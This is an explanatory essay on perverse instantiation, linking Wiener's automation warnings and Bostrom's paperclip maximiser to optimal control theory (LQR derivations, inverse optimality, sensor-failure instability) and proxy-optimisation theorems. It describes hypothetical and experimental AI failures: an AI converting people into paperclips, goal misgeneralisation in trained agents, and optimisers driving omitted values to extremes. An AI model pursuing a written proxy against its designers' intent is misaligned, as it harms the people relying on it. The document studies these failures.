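# Perverse instantiation in optimal control and AI: how a correctly implemented objective produces harm

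## What is perverse instantiation, and what does "optimal" mean in control?

Perverse instantiation means satisfying a stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who stated it. The term is recent and comes from the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), but the problem is older. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory works as programmed, but an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles may bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

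Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, also considered a military case. He thought that learning machines might well come to program the launch decision in a "push-button war". Such a machine would have to learn from a war game, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may arrive at a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

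He compared these cases to stories about literal-minded magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water and almost drowns because he cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after his son is killed by machinery at the factory where he worked. According to Wiener, the danger arises when people have described their purpose incompletely and the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to step in. He wrote that people using such a machine had better be sure that the purpose in it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". His cases were hypothetical. The real machines he could cite played checkers and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Those results support his claim that designers may fail to foresee a machine's strategy,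 but they don't show how often harm follows.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the modern term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves its final goal, as written, in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. The best-known thought experiment in this literature is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes far more capable than people and, without malice or malfunction, converts the whole world, people included, into paperclips.

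In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner argues that the word "intentions" is too vague for Bostrom's definition to rely on. People use AI largely because it finds solutions they have not thought of, and they cannot have intended those solutions. His example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The designers did not intend the move, but it was not a failure. Wolf-Brenner suspects that people confuse "unintended" with "unanticipated".

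Most of the difficulty disappears if intent means the outcomes the designers want and the limits they would insist on if asked. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win within the rules of Go, and Move 37 did not violate that intent. In another of Wolf-Brenner's examples, a vegetarian asks for a sandwich without mentioning their diet and gets ham and cheese. Wolf-Brenner argues that the sandwich-maker is not to blame, which seems right, but the sandwich still violates the intent behind the request.

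Intent is what the designer wants, including what nobody wrote down. The specification is everything the designer does write down: the objective, the constraints, the model of the world and the span of time that counts. The objective is the formal quantity that the system maximises or minimises, and it is a proxy objective if it captures only part of the intent. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might write this as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. Rudner and Toner argue that the usual design of machine learning algorithms forces designers to use simplified proxies like this, and that a good proxy becomes harder to find as the task becomes more complex.

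### An optimal control problem

Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that looks for the best way to run a process that changes over time. Every part of the specification is a formula. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Optimal control, mathematical theory of* dates the foundations of the general theory to 1956–1961, the years around Wiener's article. According to the entry, the theory looks for the best way "in an a priori described sense", so somebody has to define "best" before the mathematics can start.

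Engineers call the physical or economic system under control the plant, and the rule that turns measurements into actions on it the controller. If the plant is a heated room, a thermostat can act as the controller by measuring the temperature, comparing it with the setting and switching the heater on or off. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* reserves the name regulator for systems like this, which hold an output steady against disturbances such as wind or an opened door. A regulator has a target to stay near, whereas for a maximiser such as the paperclip AI, more is always better.

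To compute an optimal controller, the designer needs a model of the plant. Suppose that the air outside is at 5 °C, that the room loses 0.2 °C per hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the outside, and that each kilowatt of heating adds 3 °C per hour. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.2\,(x - 5) + 3u$$

where $x$ is the room temperature and $u$ is the heater's power in kilowatts. The temperature is the state, meaning the information about the present from which the model, given the heater's future power, predicts what comes next. The power is the action, or control. Constraints can limit both: this heater delivers between 0 and 2 kW, and the designer might also forbid any temperature below 10 °C.

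The designer then attaches a number, the cost, to every possible way of running the heater. In the general form that Liberzon (2011) uses in his textbook on optimal control, that number is

$$J(u) = \int_{t_0}^{t_f} L\big(t, x(t), u(t)\big)\,dt + K(t_f, x_f)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| $J(u)$ | total cost of one way of running the plant | one day's discomfort and energy use, as a single number |
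| $t$, $t_0$, $t_f$ | time, starting time, final time | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. |
| $x(t)$ | state at time $t$ | room temperature |
| $u(t)$ | action at time $t$ | heater power |
| $L$ | running cost, which accumulates at every moment | a penalty for being off target and for using power |
| $K$ | terminal cost, which depends on where things end | a penalty for a cold room at 10 p.m., or zero |
| $x_f$ | final state, $x(t_f)$ | temperature at 10 p.m. |

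Calling a control "optimal" means only that it makes $J$ as small as possible among all the controls that the constraints allow. Calling $J$ a "cost" doesn't imply that it is something unpleasant. Liberzon points out that it can be negative, in which case it represents a profit.

The optimal behavior depends heavily on the designer's choices. Suppose $L = (x-20)^2 + 25u^2$, which penalizes both distance from 20 °C and power use. Holding the room at 20 °C would take 1 kW, but through the middle of the day the optimal controller stays close to 0.9 kW and 18.5 °C. Beyond that point, extra warmth would increase the power penalty more than it reduced the discomfort penalty. The room stays below 20 °C because the designer chose a weight of 25 for the power penalty, though someone who wanted 20 °C may suspect a faulty heater.

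The horizon, the time from $t_0$ to $t_f$, also affects how the controller behaves. If $K$ is zero, the optimal controller lowers the power over the last few hours and reaches zero at exactly 10 p.m., when the room is at about 15 °C. Heat delivered at 9:59 p.m. uses energy and can hardly improve any temperature that the integral still counts. The objective does not include the comfort of anyone who sleeps in the room after 10 p.m. A terminal cost that penalizes a cold room would fix this, but the designer has to anticipate the problem.

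Over longer horizons, designers often add a discount rate, $\rho$, the rate at which the objective reduces the weight of later outcomes. This needs no new formula because $L$ may depend on time, so the designer can multiply the running cost by $e^{-\rho(t-t_0)}$. At 5% a year, damp damage that would count as 100 today counts as about 8 if it happens in 50 years.

### Four causes of harm

When a system does harm that its designers did not want, the fault can lie in the objective, in the model, in the code or in what a trained system has learned. (Rudner and Toner note that designers may also be malicious or indifferent, but then the objective may match their intent perfectly well.)

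The core of the subject is an objective that omits something, as the factory's objective counted bottles but left out sales. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a thermostat set to 68 °F that hangs near a roaring fireplace while a person working in the study is uncomfortably cold. The residents care about the whole house, but the controller acts on the temperature of one spot in it. The same chapter retells a story, which may be only a trade legend, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to "keep that reading below 300°". A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The instruction specified the reading when its purpose was to control the temperature of the batch, and in ordinary conditions nobody had reason to distinguish the two.

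A wrong model can do similar damage even when the cost function is correct. Suppose someone leaves a window ajar and the room's heat loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3 °C per hour per degree. A controller that runs the heater at a precomputed 0.9 kW now holds the room at 14 °C instead of 18.5 °C. Feedback, in which the controller measures the result and corrects for it, removes much of this sensitivity. In the chapter's cruise-control example, if the controller sets the throttle without looking at the speedometer, any percentage error in the assumed engine response produces an equal percentage error in speed. If it acts on the measured speed error with a suitably strong correction, the effect of a hill shrinks by a factor of 101. This calculation ignores the time the car takes to respond, and the chapter warns that strong feedback can make a system with such delays unstable.

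Whether harm from a wrong model counts as perverse instantiation depends on what the specification includes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) treats the world model and the safety specification as separate components. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader definition. For a system that learns from rewards, it counts the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm as parts of what the designer specifies. The broader definition suits control because an optimal controller depends on the model as much as on the cost. With the window ajar, the same cost formula has its optimum at 1.2 kW, not 0.9 kW. A controller that is optimal for an inaccurate model of the room satisfies everything the designer wrote but leaves the residents cold, which is perverse instantiation if the model counts as part of the specification.

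Perverse instantiation differs from harm caused by faulty code. Suppose a programmer feeds Fahrenheit readings into a formula that expects Celsius. When the room is at 41 °F (5 °C), the controller treats it as 41 °C and leaves the heater off. This system departs from its specification, and the programmer can fix it by correcting one line, without reconsidering the goal.

The remaining cause, also included as a contrast, arises only in systems that learn. A training procedure produces such a system's decision rule by adjusting its parameters until it scores well on the objective, and more than one goal may produce the same good scores. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. An agent that has learned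 to reach doors and one that has learned to reach red things behave the same way in training, but differently in a maze with a blue door and some red objects.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the effect in real trained systems. One agent gained reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it did not know, and lost reward for wrong visits. It trained alongside an expert bot that followed the right order. When the researchers substituted a bot that followed a wrong order, the agent went on imitating it, steering skilfully round obstacles while it kept losing reward. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but does not pursue the intended goal. When they flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is an ordinary failure to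 generalise because the agent no longer acted competently.

In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The best policy under that reward was to spare trees when few remained. But as the agent became competent, it usually stripped the whole environment, and it went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned restraint. In a variant where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it drove them extinct. Rewriting the objective would have been the wrong repair because it already favoured conservation, but an observer who saw only the agent's behaviour could easily have concluded that the objective was greedy.

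The usual names for this distinction come from Hubinger and colleagues. Outer misalignment is a gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. Inner misalignment is a gap between the training objective and the objective that the trained system pursues. Hubinger and colleagues apply the inner problem only to systems that internally search for high-scoring actions, while Shah and colleagues require only that a system's behaviour fit some other goal, whether or not the system represents that goal internally. Perverse instantiation is an outer failure. The heater's controller cannot have an inner failure, because its designer derived its actions directly from the written cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise lists poorly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation as separate sources of danger, neither of which requires malevolence.

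### Verification and validation

Engineers check for such faults through verification and validation. Verification shows that a product meets its written requirements; in NASA's guidance for systems engineers, it covers each "shall" statement. Validation shows that the product does what its users need where they will use it. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm with summarizing validation in 1984 as the question "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?" The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, adopts both terms for AI.

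Verification detects the Fahrenheit mistake but misses an omission from the objective, because the heater's behaviour matches the written cost exactly. People notice the cold bedroom only when they try to sleep in it. A wrong model passes every test that engineers run on the model itself. A wrongly learned goal does make the behaviour depart from the objective, but verification detects this only if a tester thinks to include a door painted blue.

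NASA recommends validating throughout the design process, while corrections still cost little, and testing under realistic conditions. This is hardest to do in the situation that worried Wiener, where the realistic test is the operation itself and no one can undo it. Verification avoids this problem because it can be done on paper. For example, a proof that a controller is optimal verifies it against the written cost and the written model, and the bottle factory could pass that check in full.

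## What does it prove that a controller is optimal?

A controller can be proved optimal and still be "subjectively quite unsatisfactory", in the words of the textbook chapter *Optimal control for state-space models*. A plant with a single state is enough to show how little optimality guarantees.

### The optimal gain

Let $x$ be the deviation from a target, and let the plant obey

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u$$

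If $a$ is positive, the deviation grows when nobody acts, as the temperature can in a chemical reactor whose reaction speeds up as it warms. The designer wants small deviations without too much control action, and writes

$$J = \int_0^\infty (q x^2 + u^2)\,dt$$

where the weight $q$ sets how much a deviation matters relative to action. The optimal controller for a linear plant, a quadratic cost and a fully measured state is called the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

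To find it, take any constant $p$. Along every path of the plant, $px^2$ changes at the rate $2px(ax+u)$. If the action eventually brings $x$ to zero, the total change in $px^2$ is $-px_0^2$, where $x_0$ is the starting deviation. Adding that rate inside the integral, and correcting for it outside, gives

$$J = p x_0^2 + \int_0^\infty (u + px)^2\,dt + (q + 2ap - p^2)\int_0^\infty x^2\,dt$$

Now choose $p$ so that the last bracket vanishes, which means $p^2 - 2ap - q = 0$. The first term depends only on where the plant starts, so the best the controller can do is make the squared term zero at every moment, with $u = -px$. The quadratic has two roots. The smaller one would make the deviation grow, contrary to the assumption that it dies out, so the optimal controller is

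$$u = -kx, \qquad k = a + \sqrt{a^2 + q}$$

The gain $k$ is the factor by which the controller multiplies the measured deviation. Under this controller the deviation shrinks as $e^{-(k-a)t}$, and the objective totals $kx_0^2$ over the run. In *Linear Systems*, Hespanha completes the square in the same way for plants with many states, where $p$ becomes a matrix and the quadratic becomes the algebraic Riccati equation.

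### Running the derivation backwards

Suppose instead that somebody picks the gain first, by experience or by guesswork, and then asks which cost it minimises. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, hoped that studying this question would separate the control laws that are optimal in some sense from those that are not. In the one-state plant the answer takes one line. Solving the gain formula for the weight gives

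$$q = k^2 - 2ak$$

If $a$ is positive, every gain of at least $2a$ is optimal for some non-negative $q$. The table uses $a = 1$ and a starting deviation of 1.

| Gain $k$ | Weight $q$ that makes it optimal | Deviation at time $t$ | First action demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.75 | $e^{-0.5t}$ | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | $e^{-t}$ | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | $e^{-2t}$ | −3 |
| 10 | 80 | $e^{-9t}$ | −10 |
| 100 | 9,800 | $e^{-99t}$ | −100 |

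A gain of 3 and a gain of 100 produce very different machines, and both carry a valid certificate of optimality.

The row for $k = 2$ has $q = 0$, so the cost counts only action. Doing nothing then gives the minimum cost, zero, while the deviation grows as $e^t$. A gain of 2 is optimal only if the designer also requires the deviation to die out. The textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* addresses this by guaranteeing a unique optimum for an unstable plant only when every part of the plant's motion affects the state penalty.

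Gains between 1 and 2 also stabilise the plant, but they are optimal only if the weight is negative, which means the cost rewards deviation. Requiring a controller to be optimal for a sensible cost of this form therefore rules out these gains.

Rudolf Kalman, who founded much of this theory, found the general test in 1964, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* Cut the feedback loop where the action enters the plant and inject a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. The signal travels through the plant and controller and comes back multiplied by $-L(i\omega)$, so the difference between what went in and what came back is $1 + L(i\omega)$ times the original. Kalman proved that for a plant with one input, a stabilising controller is optimal for some quadratic cost without a cross term exactly when the size of this "return difference" is at least 1 at every frequency. In the one-state plant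 $L(i\omega) = k/(i\omega - a)$, and

$$|1 + L(i\omega)|^2 = 1 + \frac{k^2 - 2ak}{\omega^2 + a^2}$$

The numerator is the weight $q$ again, so the two tests agree. With $a = 1$ and $k = 3$, the return difference is 2 at zero frequency and falls towards 1 as the frequency rises. With $k = 1.5$, it is 0.5 at zero frequency, and the controller fails the test. Kalman's condition therefore has some engineering value, because the LQR's stability margins come from it, but it sets no upper limit on the gain, so a designer cannot use it to choose between 3 and 100.

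A proof of optimality also does not help if the model is wrong about the hardware. Suppose the reactor's cooling can never exceed 5 units, a limit the derivation ignored. From a deviation of 6, full cooling still leaves the deviation growing at a rate of at least 1. Every gain in the table then fails, even though the proofs are correct. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* warns that a system the linear design predicts to be stable may become unstable once the actuator hits its limit.

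### Adding a cross term

Even the modest restriction in Kalman's test disappears if the cost may contain a product of state and action. Take

$$J = \int_0^\infty (u + kx)^2\,dt = \int_0^\infty (k^2x^2 + 2kxu + u^2)\,dt$$

The integrand is never negative, and it is zero when $u = -kx$. Any stabilising gain is therefore optimal, including the 1.5 that Kalman's test rejected. This argument doesn't depend on stability, so gains that fail to stabilise the plant are optimal too. With $a = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the deviation grows as $e^{0.5t}$, yet the cost is zero. With $k = -1$, the controller pushes the plant away from its target, and the cost is still zero.

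Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved in *Optimality of linear control systems* that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the present state is optimal for some quadratic cost with a cross term. If the cost may also include derivatives of the action, the same holds for every sufficiently smooth linear controller with a finite internal memory. Showing that a controller in that class is optimal for some quadratic cost therefore does not distinguish it from any other controller in the class.

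The cost $(u + kx)^2$ is a trick, since it is only the controller rewritten as a cost, but cross terms like its $2kxu$ are ordinary. A designer who dislikes sudden changes may penalise $(dx/dt)^2$, which in this plant equals $(ax + u)^2$ and contains the product $2axu$. *Optimal control for state-space models* uses a cost throughout that is a sum of terms $\|Dx + Fu\|^2$, and setting $D = k$ and $F = 1$ gives $(u + kx)^2$. Grimble (1979), in *Optimal control of linear systems with crossproduct weighting*, even recommended cross terms because they let the return difference fall below 1, which allows a wider range of responses.

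The same gain can also be optimal for cost functions that assign different costs to the same run. A gain of 3 minimises both $3x^2 + u^2$ and $(u + 3x)^2$, but a run starting from a deviation of 1 has a total cost of 3 under the first and 0 under the second. Knowing that a controller is optimal is therefore not enough to determine what its designer was trying to achieve.

### The argument over industrial plant

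A control system can be optimal without having any desirable properties. Control engineers argued about this in 1971. Quadratic optimal control had raised high expectations, and its advocates proposed using it to keep industrial plants near a steady operating point. In *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) replied that such control is usually not feasible and can have serious defects where it is. They also objected to the word "optimal" because it suggests that a system "has desirable properties in general", a remark that Foss (1973) quotes with approval in *Critique of Chemical Process Control Theory*.

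The first obstacle to feasibility is measurement. The LQR needs the whole state, but Foss, a chemical engineer, pointed out that real plants measure only a very small fraction of their variables. A methanol plant has at least 40 to 60 variables worth considering. Engineers can reconstruct the missing ones with an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant and corrects itself from the available measurements. But Foss cites Rosenbrock and McMorran, who found that an observer adds considerable phase advance. In effect, it anticipates where a signal is heading, which amplifies measurement noise.

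The other defect Foss reports from them is that the system may become unstable when some of the optimal controller's gains drop to zero. A gain drops to zero whenever a sensor or actuator fails or an operator switches off a loop.

It is easy to construct a case. Three stirred tanks stand in series, and each takes about an hour to follow the one before:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = u - x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_3}{dt} = x_2 - x_3$$

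Left alone, every deviation dies out. The designer cares about the product leaving the third tank and minimises the integral of $13{,}824\,x_3^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller is approximately

$$u = -(7.0\,x_1 + 31.5\,x_2 + 78.1\,x_3)$$

and under it disturbances fade at least as fast as $e^{-2.5t}$. Now the sensor on the first tank fails and reads zero, which removes the smallest of the three gains. The behaviour of the loop then depends on the roots of $s^3 + 3s^2 + 34.5s + 110.6$. A cubic like this gives decaying motion only if the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the last one, and here $3 \times 34.5$ is about 104. The tanks begin to oscillate about once an hour, and the swings double roughly every nine hours. A process that was safe without any controller has become unstable because one of its sensors broke.

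With a weight of 512 instead of 13,824, the controller survives the same failure. Both controllers are optimal, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer the safer one, because neither the cost function nor the model accounts for broken sensors. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, quote Rosenbrock and McMorran's version of the missing requirement, which is that the system should keep an adequate margin of stability when the loop gains change "in all combinations".

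The defence appeared in the same issue of the same journal, immediately before the attack. *The role and use of the stochastic linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem* (Athans, 1971) presented the linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, or LQG, which applies the LQR's gains to an optimal estimate of the state made from noisy measurements. The paper started from a nonlinear plant that the designer knows only imperfectly and built the controller in stages. The designer plans how to correct small departures from a desired response, then designs a state estimator, and finally combines the two in a feedback loop. The estimator directly answers the complaint about unmeasured states. The paper also changed the purpose of the method by treating it as a design philosophy. A companion tutorial, *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem* (Athans, 1972), did the same, emphasising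 modelling and problem formulation.

Foss conceded that Athans's approach "can give useful guidance", but he thought the usual objective, a weighted sum of squares, was "arbitrary and often partly fictitious", which made the resulting controllers only arbitrarily optimal. He also complained that an estimator as large as the plant was often impractical. Faster computers have since removed much of that difficulty, but they don't make the objective any less arbitrary.

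Early trials supported the critics. In one study, on which Athans was a consultant, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made it surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas, according to Safonov and Fan. Athans had written in 1971 that inaccurate models appeared to be the most pressing problem, and his group later worked out how much error an LQR can tolerate. The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Athans was defending a way of producing designs that an engineer would then examine. Rosenbrock and McMorran were attacking the idea that optimality is enough to justify a design, and the example of the tanks supports them on that point.

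### How engineers choose the weights

*Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* states that minimising a quadratic integral "is rarely the true design objective", because designers often cannot express the true objective mathematically, and when they can, they usually cannot solve the resulting problem. They instead solve an artificial problem that is easy, and the chapter says they should not feel guilty about doing so.

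The designer chooses the weights by trial and error, letting a computer find the optimal gains for each choice and then inspecting the simulated response. If a penalty on position alone produces a system that moves too fast, the designer adds a penalty on speed. If the actuator hits its limit, the designer raises the penalty on action. The chapter estimates that a few hours are enough to try a dozen or more combinations. It advises keeping whichever gains come closest to the design objectives, which means those objectives must exist outside the cost function.

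The one-state plant with $a = 1$ is a simple example of the procedure. Suppose a deviation of 1 must fall below 0.1 within half a time unit, and the action may never exceed 6.

- With $q = 3$ the gain is 3 and the deviation is still 0.37 at the deadline.
- With $q = 80$ the deviation is down to 0.01, but the controller demands an action of 10.
- With $q = 24$ the gain is 6, the deviation reaches 0.08 and the action just stays within its limit.

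Any $q$ between about 20.2 and 24 meets both the deadline and the action limit. A designer who settles on 24 has tuned $q$ to meet those requirements, and has not discovered that a squared unit of deviation is 24 times as bad as a squared unit of action.

Designers who judge a controller by its behaviour still use a cost function because adjusting the gains by hand is impractical when there are many states and inputs. Yokoyama describes a rocket with six controlled quantities (three of position, three of velocity) and three directions of thrust. Its controller needs 18 gains, but the speed and damping of its response supply only six conditions, so infinitely many sets of gains would meet them. Optimisation picks one set, but the designer still has to choose the weights in the cost function. A full set of quadratic weights for this rocket contains 27 numbers, or 26 if we ignore the overall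 scale, which is more than the number of gains. In practice, designers choose far fewer. For a flexible spacecraft with 26 states, Tewari (2002), in *Modern Control Design*, gave every state a weight of 200 and every torque a weight of 1. Tewari called the design successful because the outputs settled within five seconds without overshooting and the torques stayed below 0.1 newton-metres, and did not use the value of the minimised cost to judge it.

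Foss wanted this kind of judgement made explicit. A chemical plant needs several measures of quality, such as profit, largest excursion and settling time. Good control is a compromise among them that no single number can be expected to capture.

In this practice the cost is a proxy objective that designers revise until they like the simulated behaviour, so their intent enters mostly when they accept or reject what they see. This works for the conditions they simulate. An engineer who tunes the three tanks with healthy sensors may well settle on 13,824, since the response is fast and smooth in every run, and will find the instability only if they think to simulate a dead sensor on the first tank.

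## Why does optimisation push what the objective omits to extremes?

The cost function for the three tanks omitted broken sensors, but the omission did harm with only one of the two weights. Optimisation becomes systematically dangerous when an omitted quantity competes with the counted ones for the same resources. An optimiser, meaning any procedure that improves the objective, can then do so by diverting resources from the omitted quantity. The objective includes the resulting gain but not the loss, so the optimiser continues until there are no resources left to divert.

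The best-known statement of this point comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his contribution to an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of $n$ variables, when the objective depends on only $k$ of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He did not prove the claim or say how often this happens.

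A small example shows why the omitted variable goes to an extreme and does not settle at some moderate sacrifice. Suppose somebody has 12 units of labour to divide among three goods, and each unit of labour makes one unit of a good. True utility is

$$U = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \ln x_3$$

so an extra unit of a good matters less the more of it there already is. The best division is 4 units each. The proxy objective counts only the first two goods, $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$.

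| Units of each good | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99, 5.99, 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |

The last step raises the proxy by 0.03 and lowers true utility by 2.27. The optimiser still takes it because the proxy rises whenever labour moves away from the third good. Let $s$ be the amount of the third good, with the other two sharing the rest equally. Moving a little labour away from the third good raises the proxy at a rate of $2/(12-s)$ per unit, while the third good's contribution to true utility falls at a rate of $1/s$ per unit. At $s = 4$ both rates are 0.25. At $s = 0.02$ the proxy still rises at a rate of 0.17, but the third good's contribution falls at a rate of 50.

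The two counted goods, by contrast, settle near 6 units each because the objective gives each of them diminishing returns. In some problems, even the counted quantities go to extremes. An online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, connects Russell's remark with linear programming. There the objective and constraints are all linear, and if a best solution exists, one normally lies at a corner of the feasible region. The logarithms keep the first two goods away from the corners, but they cannot keep a good with no weight in the objective from going to an extreme.

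The one-state regulator shows the same effect. Its optimal gain grows without limit as the weight on action shrinks relative to the weight on deviation. If the designer drops action from the cost, no optimal gain exists, because a higher gain always removes the deviation faster and the extra action adds nothing to the cost.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this kind of loss is certain and how large it can become. In their model, a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and a state $s$ lists the value of each. The human's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. The human can change the world only through a robot.

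A resource constraint makes a state $s$ feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. This assumes that the attributes compete, since lowering any one of them always frees resources for the others. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum value $b_i$.

The robot receives a proxy utility $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and rises with each of them. It improves the world step by step. If $f(t)$ is the rate at which it changes the state at time $t$, then

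$$s^{(t)} = s^{(0)} + \int_0^t f(v)\,dv$$

and every state along the way must be feasible. The model leaves the robot's method open and assumes only that the robot eventually brings the proxy as close as anyone likes to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value. Nobody changes the proxy along the way.

The first theorem is a precise version of Russell's remark for this setting. If the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not yet have converged.

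Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this end state "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose a contract guarantees at least 4 units of the third good. Optimising the proxy then leads to 4 units of each good, which is the best possible division. With a guarantee of 3 units, true utility ends at 4.11, just below the maximum of 4.16. The badly incomplete objective does almost no damage in either case because the guaranteed minimum is high.

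The second theorem says when the damage has no limit. It concerns the set of states that are feasible and at least as good as some level $u$:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

The condition is that this set is compact for every $u$. Because $C$ and $U$ are continuous, the set only needs to be bounded. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must therefore make it either impossible or worse than $u$.

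Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds exactly when the following guarantee does. Take any level $u$, any continuous proxy that rises with each of its $J < L$ attributes, and any omitted attribute $k$. Then there is a number $B$ such that, if the floor $b_k$ lies below $B$, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or lower. (If the proxy keeps fluctuating and never settles at its highest value, true utility may recover at times, but it keeps falling back.)

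The proof that compactness is enough uses the same exchange as the first theorem. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states with utility of at least $u$, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, reducing the omitted attribute $k$ slightly, which a low enough floor permits, frees resources to increase a counted attribute. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least $u$. A robot that maximises the proxy must therefore end in a state with utility below $u$.

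For the converse, suppose the set is not bounded for some $u$. Then some attribute can grow or shrink without limit while utility stays at or above $u$, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that the robot can maximise by changing that attribute in that direction. Perfect substitutes are a simple case. If utility were $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, moving from 4 units each to 6, 6 and 0 would leave the total at 12, so omitting the third good from the proxy would not reduce utility.

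The three goods with logarithms do meet the condition, once each good is measured by its logarithm $a_i = \ln x_i$ so that attributes can take any real value. Utility is then $a_1 + a_2 + a_3$ and the constraint is $e^{a_1} + e^{a_2} + e^{a_3} \le 12$. Each $a_i$ is at most $\ln 12$, or about 2.48, so when utility is at least $u$, each $a_i$ is at least $u - 4.97$. The set is therefore bounded, so the theorem applies.

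The order of the quantities in the theorem matters because $B$ depends on $u$. Any fixed set of floors limits the damage, since utility cannot fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor. In the example, true utility falls below zero only if the third good can drop to less than about 0.028 units, and it reaches −10 only if that good can drop to about a millionth of a unit. Outcomes can be arbitrarily bad only if an omitted good can almost vanish and people's utility has no lower limit as it does. Some things people care about may be like that, but the theorem assumes this, so it cannot prove it.

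Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a milder case, a content recommendation platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the attributes can add up to no more than 100. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because those are easier to measure. As the platform optimises this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair, and in each case utility eventually drops below its starting value.

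The fall in utility is serious, but it has a limit. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. If the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, its optimum is about 7.07 of each and zero of the other two, for a total of 14.1, which is about 30% below the best possible. Pushing the other two below zero would not raise the proxy, because the square of a negative number also uses up attention.

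To explain why early gains turn into losses, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility that one more unit of resource would add if it went to that attribute. For the three goods it is $1/x_i$. Moving labour from a plentiful good to a scarce one increases utility, even if the optimiser does so because its objective omits the plentiful good. Once the omitted good has become the scarce one, taking more labour from it reduces utility. The compactness condition holds if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, every attribute's marginal use of resources stays above some positive minimum, and each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and eventually approaches zero.

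### Counting everything with the wrong weights

A designer who lists every attribute may still have only a proxy for the true utility function. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered too narrow a class of proxies, since a proxy may respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true utility function.

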